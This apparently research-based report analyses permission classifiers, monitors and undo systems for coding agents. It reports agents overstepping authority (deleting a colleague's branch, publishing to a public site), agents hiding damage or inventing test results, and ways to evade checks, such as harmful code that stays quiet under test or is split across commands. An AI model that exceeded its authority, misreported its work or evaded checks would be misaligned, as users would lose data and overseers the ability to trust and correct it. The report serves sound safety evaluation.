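The same arithmetic explains why there is a second stage. The first stage alone would block about 85,000 harmless actions per million and stop only about ten more harmful ones than the two stages together. Most users would accept missing those ten to avoid so many false blocks if the ten were minor, but not if one of them wiped a live database. Users can't decide whether the second stage is worthwhile from error rates that count every harmful action equally.

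False alarms also add up over a long run. At a rate of 0.4%, an agent would trigger twenty in about 5,000 checked actions, which is enough to bring in the user even if the agent has done nothing wrong.

False alarms also make customers' reports harder to interpret. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), published by Anthropic, the software company Gusto reports that about 10% of its sessions included a block, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But with a 0.4% false alarm rate, about 10% of sessions would include a false alarm if each session had 26 checked actions. The 10% figure therefore doesn't show that the blocks were useful, though they may well have been.

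### A test with deliberately vague requests

Ji, Li and colleagues ran the first independent evaluation of auto mode in April 2026 (*Measuring the Permission Gate*). They wrote 128 requests to delete branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. Each simulated workplace contained things the user had authorised the agent to change alongside similar things it should leave alone, such as a colleague's branch with nearly the same name.

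The agent attempted 142 unsafe changes, and auto mode allowed 115 of them, a miss rate of 81%. Fifty-one of the 142 were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without checking. The classifier checked the other 91 and allowed 64 of them, or 70%. It also blocked 32% of the safe actions it checked.

Ji and colleagues say these figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they designed their requests to be hard. They tested one model and used another to judge which actions were unsafe. A person who rechecked 50 of those judgements agreed with 44. The unchecked edits may also be less common in ordinary work, because the agent in the simulation often couldn't find the proper command and instead edited the file that listed the jobs or stored objects.

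The branch results are especially relevant because those agents used only ordinary git commands, all of which went to the classifier. It still allowed 17 of 22 unsafe actions. Ji and colleagues found that it tended to stop commands that deleted many things at once but rarely flagged a command that named a single wrong branch. A bulk deletion looks dangerous from the command alone, but the classifier would need information about the server to identify a branch as somebody else's, and the design withholds most of that information.

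So auto mode might well have stopped the deletion in the original branch case, where the agent removed a whole group of branches. It would be less likely to stop an agent from deleting just one branch that a colleague still needed.

### From option to default

Auto mode began as a research preview for Claude Team customers, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, and became the default on individual and team plans on August 14, 2026. The product's *Permission modes* documentation shows that later versions also start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode on other plans. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its other Claude apps.

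Anthropic based its case on the experiment with paid testers and on the flagged sessions, in which serious unintended harm was less common with auto mode (2.4%) than with manual approval (6.3%). A model had scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of the harm and, separately, for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. "Serious" meant a severity score of at least 7, the level of deleting rows from a live database. Auto mode had the lower rate of unintended harm at every severity level Anthropic tested.

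Users chose their own mode, which could explain part of the gap. One engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that he turns off auto mode and checks each action by hand when he works on live infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions contain more of the work that could cause serious harm.

The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged each kind of session. If it flagged auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones, serious harm would be more common with auto mode across all sessions. But people use auto mode for long runs, which give an agent more chances to do damage, so a comparison per action might favor auto mode even more. The result is encouraging, but it can't show how much of the difference the classifier caused.

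Anthropic also paid for outside tests, in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but it also missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

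Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded when Anthropic's latest models ran without permission checks, so in this test the models themselves resisted nearly every attack and the classifier had almost nothing left to stop. The attacks had also been tuned against an older Claude model, and attacks tuned against the current models might succeed more often.

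Anthropic has since given the classifier some of the context it lacked. The classifier now receives the current state of the project before a git command that could discard unsaved work, and it can check whether an upload's destination is public or private. It should also now never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation, even if the user asks.

### Willison's doubts

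Simon Willison, who had pointed out the classifier's misses, worried more about prompt injection than about accidents, and he wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He gave the example of a software package whose instructions include a setup step that secretly runs harmful code. He couldn't see how any version of auto mode would protect against this, because the command looks routine.

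He prefers to limit what the agent can reach, so that a successful attacker can steal or damage little. This matters most when nobody is watching. Soldani (2026) points out in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* that a scheduled run can use every credential connected to the account, and that a classifier approves its actions instead of a person.

### Steering an agent that has lost its way

Auto mode checks whether an action is allowed, while other monitors check whether the agent is still making progress and advise it if it isn't. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes one such monitor, LivePlan, for agents that fix reported bugs.

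Each time the agent proposes a step, LivePlan uses ordinary code to compare the run so far with ten warning patterns. If the pattern is serious, such as changing code before finding the fault, submitting a fix without testing it, or repeating the same actions in a loop, LivePlan holds back the step and gives the agent advice. If the pattern might be harmless, such as spending more than a set number of steps on one phase of the work, LivePlan lets the step go ahead and gives its advice afterwards.

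The advice usually comes from a stronger model, which reads the problem and the recent steps and suggests only what to do next. LivePlan calls this model at most once every five steps and uses standard messages in between. After five blocks in a row, LivePlan lets the agent continue, so the monitor can't block it forever.

Liu and colleagues tested LivePlan with three agent models on two sets of programming tasks. The share of tasks solved rose by 5.0 to 15.2 percentage points (9.9 on average), at an extra cost of about $0.08 per task. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest gain, from 13.2% to 28.4%.

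They also tried consulting the stronger model every five steps, whether or not anything seemed wrong. This helped Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly as much overall, but it also led the agent to fail 11 tasks that it had solved without help, compared with two under LivePlan. Liu and colleagues argue that a model asked to diagnose a problem is inclined to find one. As with auto mode, a check that runs constantly while work is going well produces many false alarms, and an agent that follows bad advice loses more than one retry.

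Some of LivePlan's benefit must come from the stronger model's knowledge, since that model gave hints to a weaker one. But another team also measured improvements, of 9.7 and 11.3 points, when it ran LivePlan on 300 tasks with two other agent programs (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026, *Cadence*).

They also found that LivePlan mainly misses failures in which the agent neither loops nor stalls. In a preliminary trial, 152 tasks failed, and LivePlan gave no advice in 35 of them. In those 35, the agents had changed the wrong code, written a faulty fix or repaired only part of the problem. Their own monitor, Cadence, has a model read the run at intervals, which grow longer while things go well and shorten after a serious mistake. It raised one agent's success rate from 17.0% to 42.3%. When the agent ran on a stronger model, its success rate rose only from 48.3% to 53.0%, so the gains for today's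 best models may be modest.

These monitors are meant to help the agent finish its task, which is different from keeping it within its authority. In the branch case, the agent listed the branches, matched the old ones and deleted them without getting stuck. None of LivePlan's ten patterns describes a run that goes smoothly but produces the wrong result.

### When the agent stops to ask

An agent can also stop to ask the user a question. It has one advantage over auto mode's classifier because it has read the output of its tools, such as the list of remote branches in the branch case.

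A block can also lead to a question for the user. In an example from Anthropic's own staff, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode's classifier blocked the attempt, which Claude had not questioned, and the user was asked what to do next.

Without such a nudge, agents often don't notice that they have reached a limit. Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave Claude Code pairs of harmless tasks that differed only in whether the prompt stated what the user had authorised. The rate of overeager actions was 0% with the statement and 17.1% without it, so the agent was much worse at inferring limits than at following stated ones.

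The product's design also matters. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review that covers the same benchmark, reports that OpenHands, which is built to ask before it continues, overreached substantially less than more permissive products such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. These products differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of asking.

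### What agents do to files

If checks and questions both fail, the user may still be able to undo the damage. Zhong and colleagues examined what damage there was to undo in their 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. In 207 of the reports, an agent had caused harm or someone had demonstrated an attack. The other 83 described weaknesses with no demonstrated harm.

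Of the 207 cases, 44% involved overwriting or otherwise changing files, 39% involved deletion and 17% involved leaked secrets. The harm reached beyond the project folder in 42% of cases. Where the report described the agent's reaction, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had happened, and another 11% gave a false account, such as inventing test results. Users who rely on the agent to report its mistakes may therefore not learn of them.

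Zhong and colleagues also sorted all 290 reports by cause, and many had more than one. The model contributed to 168, for example by deleting files that the user wanted to archive. The software around the model contributed to 218, often because its protection covered only one way to take an action. In 77 reports, the product restricted its own file tools, but the agent could reach the same files through the shell. Ji and colleagues found the reverse in auto mode, where the classifier checks the shell but the agent can make the same change with the file editor.

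This collection is useful for showing which kinds of protection fail, but like other collections of public reports, it can't show how often agents damage files.

Version control, for instance, protects less than many programmers assume. Git doesn't cover files outside the project, files the user has told it to ignore, or work not yet saved to its history. The agent can also delete that history, which sits in an ordinary folder. These gaps weaken Anthropic's reason for letting edits inside the project go unchecked, though they matter less to a programmer who saves work to Git often and keeps a copy elsewhere.

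### Staged changes and snapshots

YoloFS, the file system that Zhong and colleagues built, is designed to make an agent's changes reversible from the start. It works like this:

1. The agent's commands run against a view of the user's files. Any change goes into a separate store and leaves the originals untouched.
2. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted.
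3. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try another method.
4. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and accepts or discards them. The agent can't accept its own changes.

Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before letting a command open protected files. If nobody answers in time, it denies access.

Zhong and colleagues tested this on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10. In the other, it inspected the program first and asked the user. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight of the 11, although nobody had told it to look for any.

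In the remaining three tasks, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. One deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original. The agent took this to be a normal part of deployment. The user had yet to review the changes and could still have rejected them, but would have had to spot something that the agent had seen and thought harmless.

These projects were only 10 to 41 lines long, and an unexpected deletion is easy to notice in a project that small. On the 112 routine tasks, YoloFS cut the average number of times the user had to respond from 0.9 to 0.4 per task.

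### Running a command before judging it

YoloFS relies on the agent to recognise its own mistakes. Caper, a system presented in *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), combines undo with an independent check. The paper gives the example of "make clean", a standard command that normally removes temporary build files. Projects define the command themselves, so it can delete only those files in one project and the source code as well in another. A classifier that reads only the command can't distinguish the two cases.

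Caper takes a snapshot of an isolated environment, runs the command there without a network connection, and records what the command does. It condenses the record into a short report of the files changed, the secrets read and the connections attempted. A model compares these effects with the user's request. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves them; otherwise, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

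To test this, the researchers expanded the YoloFS tasks to a set of 102 dangerous tasks and paired each with a "safe twin" that used the same request and command but did no hidden damage. The table shows how often the dangerous tasks ended in harm and how often the system blocked the command that a safe twin needed.

| System | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
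| No approval | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | 35.3% | – |
| Caper | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The auto mode result supports Willison's worry about routine commands that hide harmful code. However, the agent and the classifier both ran on non-Anthropic models, so the 62.7% doesn't measure the product customers use.

Caper's own approving model also did badly without the report of effects. It blocked 61.8% of the safe twins because it could not tell them from the dangerous tasks. With the report, it blocked 1.0%. For this kind of harm, better information helped far more than greater caution. The extra cost was small, about $0.002 per task in another set of tests.

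YoloFS did worse here than in its creators' tests, where the agent ran on a different model. The agent reversed changes in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks. It reversed nothing in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm. The score appears to count all damage the agent left in place, including damage that a user might have rejected in the final review.

Caper observes only one run of each command, so harmful code could escape detection by doing nothing harmful when it detects the test environment, or by delaying the harm until later. An attacker could also split a harmful change across several commands that each look harmless. Neither set of tests included an attacker who adapted to Caper in these ways.

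### What can't be undone

Restoring a snapshot brings back files on one machine, but it can't recall a message, cancel a payment or make a leaked password secret again. In a second set of 682 tasks, which included leaks of secrets, 21.2% ended in harm with YoloFS and 19.7% with no approval system. The difference is small, but undo gave no overall protection on these tasks. Caper attributes this to credentials, which nobody can take back once an agent has sent them.

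Actions with outside effects therefore need a check before they happen. Some of Anthropic's customers have set the same rule. The platform engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, told Vorwerck that he set auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails, because he doesn't want Claude to contact people on his behalf.

YoloFS couldn't have undone the deletion of the remote branches, because they were on a server it doesn't control. Caper would have blocked the command's network access and reported that it had tried to connect, so somebody would still have had to decide whether to allow the connection. After the deletion, the team could recover the branches only if the server kept a backup or a colleague still had a copy.

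## Where an error is cheapest to catch

Software engineers have long believed that a mistake costs more to fix the later someone finds it. The evidence for this is weaker than commonly assumed, and it covers only some of the losses an agent's mistake can cause. If the belief did hold for agents, people would do best to put most of their effort into training, testing and launch.

### The rule that late fixes cost more

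The usual source for the claim that errors cost less to fix early is a chart in *Software Engineering Economics*, a 1981 textbook by the engineer Barry Boehm. The chart drew on projects at IBM, the defence contractor TRW, the telephone company GTE and Bell Labs. In large projects, fixing a mistake cost roughly 100 times as much just before delivery as at the start. The increase was much smaller in small projects. The usual explanation is that one sentence in a requirements document can determine hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of a manual, so someone who corrects the sentence late has to correct all of those too.

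Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, looked for the data behind the rule that errors are harder to fix the later they are found. Nearly every citation led back to Boehm's book or his related work. One later report listed nine entries as studies of the effect, but only Boehm's used real project data, and several of the others were invented examples.

Menzies and colleagues then tested the rule on 171 commercial projects from 2006 to 2014, whose developers had logged the time they spent on each task. The median coding mistake took 10 minutes to fix in a code review and 13 in system testing. For mistakes in the requirements, the medians were 13 and 24 minutes. Fix times varied so much that neither difference was statistically significant. The largest significant increase was for mistakes made during planning, from 8 minutes to 24. They suggest that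 better languages and tools have made late changes easier since the 1970s, when programmers worked with punch cards.

All 171 teams used the Team Software Process, in which developers check their own and each other's work at every phase. Teams this careful may catch the worst mistakes before they spread. Two of the paper's authors also worked for the institute that promotes the process. The data stop at delivery. Engineers at Toshiba and IBM have reported that fixing a mistake after delivery costs over 100 times as much as fixing it early, but they didn't publish the supporting figures.

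A modest version of the rule that mistakes are easier to fix when found early may still hold. *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake*, a Shape of Code blog post, plots 7,000 defects from one safety-critical project. Fix time rose roughly with the square root of the number of phases between the mistake and its discovery, so a mistake found four phases later took about twice as long to fix as one found one phase later. According to the post, people who recommend early detection tend to forget that detection costs money. Someone who won't read a requirements document may be willing to try the software, and some mistakes appear only when the parts run together.

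### Repairing a mistake and paying for its damage

Menzies and colleagues measured the time people spent on repairs before anyone used the software. Agents often need little time for such repairs. An agent that writes the wrong code in a sandbox can usually rewrite it in minutes, so finding the error late wastes some computing time and mildly frustrates the reviewer.

A mistake can also do damage before anyone finds it. In conventional development, a bug can't hurt customers until the team has tested and delivered the software. An agent with access to live systems can do damage at any step. In the branch case, correcting the mistake would have taken almost no effort until the delete command ran and the team lost its branches. The harm from an agent's most serious errors therefore depends on whether someone catches them before an irreversible action, which might come at the third step of a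 run or the three-hundredth.

### How far an early mistake travels

Many of these errors start early. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,184 failed runs on command-line tasks by seven models in three agent programs. The error that decided the outcome came at a median of step 7, the point after which the agent never recovered at about step 12, and the first visible sign of trouble at about step 16, in runs that typically lasted 27 steps. The chance to recover was usually shorter than those medians suggest. The median gap between the decisive error and the point of no recovery was only one step, and in 39% of runs both came at the same step.

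In one run, the agent had to build a website inside a project folder. At step 2, its command to enter the folder failed without an error message, so the agent assumed it had worked and built every page in the wrong place. Nothing looked wrong until step 23, when git reported that the agent wasn't in a project folder.

An early error doesn't always make a run fail, however. Agents made and corrected at least one error in 71% of the successful runs, and a typical recovery took five steps. They responded to a warning sign in time in 92% of the successful runs, compared with 37% of the failed ones. The "point of no recovery" is only the point after which that agent, working alone, didn't recover. A person could have moved the website to the right folder at step 23. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may notice more.

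Zhao and colleagues found it hard to catch these errors as they happen. They gave a separate model the first part of each run and asked whether the agent was already past recovery. The model caught 18% of the unrecoverable runs when it knew only the task's name and 29% when it also had the task's main requirements. Even then, it rarely flagged a run before recovery became impossible. The requirements helped most with failures that look like normal work. For example, detection rose from 3% to 22% when the agent had ignored an instruction, but only from 38% to 42% when something in the environment had blocked the agent.

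*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original error typically came about 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on the contradiction. An orchestrating agent often noticed that the team was stuck in a loop and made a new plan, but kept the false belief that had caused the loop.

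They also judged which controls could have addressed each error. An independent judge reading the overlooked evidence could have addressed 74%, a fixed statement of the task at the start 67%, and human review 33%. Restoring an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the fault lay in the plan or the instructions, so the agent would have repeated it. Wang and colleagues didn't rerun the agents with these controls in place, and a language model did the annotation, so the percentages are educated guesses. Almost none of the runs touched a shared system, so they show how errors spread through an agent's work but not what the errors do outside it.

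Early errors are the hardest to find, even in hindsight. *TrajAudit* (2026) describes a tool that searches a failed run for the decisive error. The tool's accuracy was 54–57% for errors in the middle of the run but only 19–26% for errors in the first fifth. Its wrong answers usually pointed to a later step, on average 14.5 steps too late. A flawed plan often has no visible effect until the agent acts on it.

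### What a check is worth

Early checks can therefore prevent a lot of damage but may have little to go on. A simple cost model puts the two together. Let *p* be the chance that a task leads to a harmful action, *q* the share of harmful actions that a check catches in time, and *H* the cost of the harm. A check is worth adding when its cost per task, *c*, satisfies

*c* < *p* × *q* × *H*

What goes into *c* depends on the stage:

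- At design time, the developer pays once, so a change that costs *C* and serves *N* tasks costs *C*/*N* per task.
- At launch, the user pays once per task.
- At runtime, somebody pays for every action, so a check that costs *k* per action costs *nk* for a task with *n* actions.

This is a version of a standard rule for decisions under uncertainty. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies the rule to AI answers, which a system should send for human review when the chance of a fault exceeds the cost of review divided by the cost of releasing a faulty answer. That form assumes the reviewer catches every fault. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) allows for reviewers who make mistakes. If *r* is the chance that an error remains after review, review is worthwhile only when *p* − *r* > *c*/*H*. A reviewer who introduces more errors than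 they remove makes *r* larger than *p*, so the review isn't worthwhile even if it's free.

Suppose that 1 task in 200 leads to a harmful action costing $2,000, so the expected harm is $10 per task. The user's time costs $60 an hour, and each task involves 50 permission prompts that take 10 seconds each. The table's two runtime catch rates come from Anthropic's experiment with planted commands. The other numbers are assumptions or are calculated from them.

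| Check | Cost per task | Harm avoided per task | Pays if the harm costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 permission prompts, catching 13.6% | $8.33 | $1.36 | about $12,250 |
| Launch review, catching 40% | $2.00 | $4.00 | $1,000 |
| Action classifier, catching 89% | $0.10 | $8.90 | about $22 |
| Training change, halving the harm | $20,000 once | $5.00 | $2,000, after 4,000 tasks |

The earliest check is the best value only for a developer with enough customers. A product that handles a million tasks a day would recover the $20,000 in about six minutes, while a team that runs ten tasks a day would need more than a year. The classifier comes last, but it costs so little per task that it is worth using in almost every case.

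The prompts lose money mainly because people miss so many harmful actions. A user who caught every one would save $10 for $8.33 of their time, which is just worthwhile. Asking less often would also help. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw a prompt explaining an action's combined effect refused about 76% of harmful requests and took about 33 seconds per decision. Fifty of those prompts would cost nearly $28 of the user's time and save $7.58. They would pay for themselves if the product could narrow the 50 actions to 13 or fewer without ever leaving out the harmful one. It is far from certain that a product could do this, and the 76% may not hold in ordinary work.

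### How far to trust the numbers

The result for the classifier is fairly robust. Ji and colleagues found that auto mode missed 81% of unsafe changes when requests were deliberately vague. Catching only the other 19% would still save $1.90 per task, at a cost of $0.10. If the classifier checks all 50 actions and wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless ones, it causes one false alarm every five tasks. If each took a minute of the user's time, that would add $0.20 to the cost per task. Before counting false alarms, the classifier would cost more than it saves only if harm occurred in fewer than about 1 task in 17,800.

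The case for the launch review is more sensitive to its assumptions. The review costs more than it saves if fewer than 1 task in 400 leads to harm, and nobody has measured its 40% catch rate. Its value also depends on whether the classifier is already in place. If it is, and the two checks miss errors independently, the remaining harm costs $1.10 per task and the review saves $0.44 of that, less than its $2 cost. But if the harm comes mostly from vague requests, of which the classifier catches 19%, the review saves $3.24 per task and is worth keeping.

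A reviewer's time can cost more than their hourly wage. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a workplace in which every AI output has to pass through the same few people, so each extra minute of review delays all the outputs still waiting. The longer the queue, the riskier an output has to be to justify a close review.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that AI reviewers now catch so many defects that the few left for people to find no longer justify the time human review takes, which it puts at 10–15% of developers' working hours in large organisations. It is right to weigh the remaining defects against that time, but their severity matters as well as their number. A single defect that only a person would notice could do more harm than all those hours are worth if it destroyed a customer's data.

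Expected values also don't show how large the worst loss could be. A $2,000 loss in 1 task of 200 and a $2 million loss in 1 task of 200,000 both come to $10 per task. A small company can absorb the first loss but might not survive the second, so it would be sensible to spend more than the amount given by the formula on preventing the second.

### Inspect everything or nothing

Factories face a similar problem when they decide whether to inspect incoming parts. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains a rule for this from *Out of the Crisis* (1986), by the quality expert W. Edwards Deming. The rule uses the ratio of the cost of inspecting one part to the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a bad one. If the share of bad parts is below that ratio, the factory inspects none of them; if it's above, the factory inspects them all.

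In one of Deming's examples, a television maker tested every circuit at $0.30 each. Repairing a set with a bad circuit cost $30, so testing saved money only if more than 1 circuit in 100 was bad. The actual rate was 1.5 in 10,000. With 60 circuits in each set, the company was wasting $17.76 per television. In another example, a department store could check a transaction for $0.25, and a mistake cost $500 to correct later. Checking saved money if more than 1 transaction in 2,000 had a mistake. The actual rate was 1 in 1,000, so the store should have checked every transaction.

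The same arithmetic applies to permission prompts. If each prompt costs $0.167 and each harm costs $2,000, a perfect inspector breaks even when 1 action in 12,000 is harmful. In the example above, 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, so a perfect inspector should check every action. A person who catches 13.6% of harmful actions breaks even at about 1 in 1,600, so they should not check any actions in that example.

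Deming's rule has conditions that agents don't always meet. The rule requires a final test that catches every product with a bad part before it leaves the factory, but an agent's deletion or email has already taken effect by the time anyone inspects the finished work. The rate of bad parts must also be stable, so even a company that inspects nothing has to sample occasionally to confirm this. An agent's error rate could change with a new model version or an unfamiliar task. Michel Baudin's blog (2017) describes how lean manufacturers check everything from a new supplier until quality improves, then accept shipments from trusted suppliers without inspection. Users of coding agents also relax their checks over time, but seldom because they have measured how often the agent goes wrong.

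The rule applies to one kind of part at a time. For an agent, this means sorting actions by risk and applying the rule to each group separately. Reading a file might never be worth checking, while deleting something on a shared server might always be. Applying the rule to an average over both groups would give the wrong answer for at least one of them.

Errors that spread can also make partial inspection the best policy. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a model in which each unreviewed action becomes more dangerous as more of the others go unreviewed. Let *a* be the share of actions without review, *k* the cost of reviewing one action, *h* the basic expected harm from an unreviewed one and β the strength of the spreading. The cheapest share to leave unreviewed, when it lies between 0 and 1, is

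*a*\* = (*k* − *h*) / (2β*h*)

With no spreading, people should review either all of an agent's actions or none, as in Deming's rule. In the paper's examples, people should review about a fifth of an agent's actions if its expected harm is about a third of the review cost, and almost all of them if it is 80%. These figures are illustrative because nobody has estimated β for real agents and because the model treats reviewed actions as safe, which the results for permission prompts contradict.

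AI reviewers seem to prefer checking everything or nothing, even when that's the wrong policy. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), instances of a Claude model reviewed drafts by another AI in 540 separate sessions, with instructions that stated the error rate and the costs. Almost every reviewer checked either every line or none, although partial checks would have been useful in this set-up. At an error rate of 2%, three in four checked nothing. At 5%, where a full check and no check cost nearly the same, 54% checked every line.

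### Where factories put their inspectors

A factory with many production stages must also decide where to inspect. *A review on optimisation of part quality inspection planning* (Rezaei-Malek, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2018) describes the two extremes. Inspecting after every stage finds defects quickly but may cost more than it saves. A single inspection at the end is cheap, but a defect from the first stage may mean repeating all the others. The cheapest plan usually lies in between and depends on how often inspectors make mistakes and whether the factory can rework a bad part or has to scrap it.

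Eppen and Hurst (1974), in *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process*, worked out the cheapest inspection policy for a factory whose inspectors sometimes make mistakes. At each stage, a single threshold usually separated the situations where the factory should inspect from those where it shouldn't, but they found exceptions.

For agents, this work suggests putting a check just before a step that is expensive to repeat or impossible to undo. A factory's stages are known in advance, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes, so the check has to be tied to a type of action rather than to a fixed position such as step 12. For example, the rule could be to inspect every deletion on a shared server, whenever it occurs in the run.

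### Editing the plan or supervising the work

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of human checks at two stages. In a simulation, 248 people used an AI assistant for six everyday tasks. The assistant first wrote a plan and then carried it out one step at a time. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or change each action, some could do both and some could do neither. The table shows the percentage of participants whose task ended correctly.

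| Task | Assistant's plan | Neither | Edit plan only | Supervise actions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | Flawed | 0 | 10 | 0 | 13 |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 78 | 66 | 72 | 75 |
| TV repair booking | Flawed | 44 | 36 | 42 | 52 |
| Weekday alarm | Sound | 95 | 75 | 89 | 82 |
| Return flights | Sound | 98 | 92 | 91 | 90 |
| Trip to Japan | Sound | 6 | 3 | 23 | 22 |
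| Average | | 54 | 47 | 53 | 56 |

In the currency task, the plan put two trades into one step. The assistant could take only one action per step, so it always missed a trade. Participants who edited the plan could split the step, and a few did. Those who only supervised the actions never succeeded, because by then they couldn't add a step.

In the Japan trip task, the plan was fine, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, so editing the plan couldn't prevent the error. Supervising the assistant's actions raised the success rate from 6% to 23%. This was the only task where supervision made a significant difference.

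In the alarm task, the plan was already sound, and participants made it worse by editing it. Success fell from 95% to 75% when they edited the plan without supervising the agent's actions.

However, editing brought no significant gain in the card and repair tasks, where the plans' flaws were subtler. People were bad at telling which plans needed work. Among participants who saw the assistant's plans but couldn't edit them, only 3% to 21% distrusted each flawed plan. This is another reason not to draw strong conclusions from how often Claude Code's users reject plans.

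None of the four arrangements did significantly better on average. Participants who edited plans reported more mental effort, time pressure and frustration, and were less confident in the plans afterwards. Plan review also can't prevent every error. Even with high-quality plans, about a third of the tasks ended wrongly, mostly because the assistant filled in a detail incorrectly or couldn't produce a valid action.

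The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, now a very old model, and the participants were crowdworkers with none of their own money at stake. Today's agents would probably handle most of these tasks without help, so the success rates are a poor guide to current products. If the plans were better, users' edits would also be less likely to fix a flaw and more likely to spoil a sound plan. The link between where an error arises and which check can repair it depends less on the model.

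### Sorting errors by when they first show

A check can't catch an error that isn't visible yet, so it isn't worth adding for that purpose. It therefore helps to ask when each type of error first becomes visible and what someone would have to look at to see it.

| Type of error | First visible | What someone has to look at |
|---|---|---|
| A bad habit or a gap in the model's knowledge | Design time | Results from many test runs |
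| Permissions wider than the task needs | Launch | The agent's accounts, tools and allow-rules |
| An ambiguous or incomplete request | Launch, or once the agent has explored | The request beside the material it refers to |
| A misunderstood goal | Launch, if there is a plan | The plan beside what the user wanted |
| A false belief about the surroundings | Runtime | The evidence for the belief |
| The wrong target or setting | Runtime, just before the action | The exact action and what it will affect |
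| A hidden effect of a routine command | Runtime, in a trial run | Changes made in an isolated copy |
| A neglected instruction | Runtime or final review | The work beside the original instructions |
| A harmful pattern of acceptable actions | After many actions | The agent's record, grouped by who or what it affected |

The failures that Zhao and colleagues classified give a rough idea of the proportions, at least for coding agents. About 33% came from missing knowledge or skill, which a developer can test for before release. In another 43%, the agent mishandled what it found during the run by trusting an unverified assumption, misreading output, ignoring a warning or acting before checking. A plan would have revealed some of those assumptions, but many concerned surroundings that nobody had looked at when the task began. In about 15% the agent neglected an explicit instruction, and in most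 of the rest something outside its control blocked it. These were failures to finish a task, and harmful actions may have a different mix of causes.

Dealing with an error sometimes takes less effort before or after the stage at which it first becomes visible. A developer can't see that a particular request is ambiguous, but can train the model to ask about ambiguous requests in general. Conversely, a tester might find that a model doesn't know some obscure tool, but an organisation that never uses the tool can safely ignore the problem.

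People also tend to notice the consequence of an error before the error itself. Jarmak illustrates this with one planning mistake that produces four visible defects. A reviewer who fixes only the defects has to make four repairs and leaves the mistake in the plan, where it can cause a fifth. If the reviewer finds the mistake, they can correct the plan once and have the agent redo the work. That takes little effort if the four defects are all in code nobody has used yet, but if one of them was an email to a customer, correcting the plan won't unsend it.

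## When a later check makes up for an earlier gap

If an action classifier misses a dangerous command, the person at the keyboard may still notice it. How much this second check helps depends on how often people catch the commands the classifier misses, and their overall detection rate can be a poor guide to that.

### How miss rates combine

Suppose that one check misses 10% of harmful actions and another misses 20%, and that an action goes ahead only if both allow it. If the misses are independent, the pair misses 10% × 20% = 2%. But if every action that gets past the better check also gets past the weaker one, the pair misses 10%, and the weaker check adds nothing. The general rule is

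*M* = *m*₁ × *m*₂′

where *M* is the pair's miss rate, *m*₁ is the miss rate of one check, and *m*₂′ is the other check's miss rate on the harmful actions that the first one let through. The other check's ordinary miss rate can stand in for *m*₂′ only if the misses are independent.

Anthropic's experiment with planted commands makes it possible to calculate *m*₂′, because 1,053 testers and the classifier judged the same commands. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction.

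| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers refused 13.6% of all the commands. If their misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed. They caught 6, or about 5%. A shortfall that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

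The classifier alone caught 89.0% of the commands, and the classifier and testers together caught 89.6%, so a person answering every prompt would have added about 0.6 percentage points. The combined rate would have been 90.5% if the testers and the classifier had missed commands independently.

The overlap makes little difference here because the testers caught so few commands. It matters far more when both checks are good. Two checks that each miss 10% would together miss 1% if their misses were independent, but up to 10% if they weren't.

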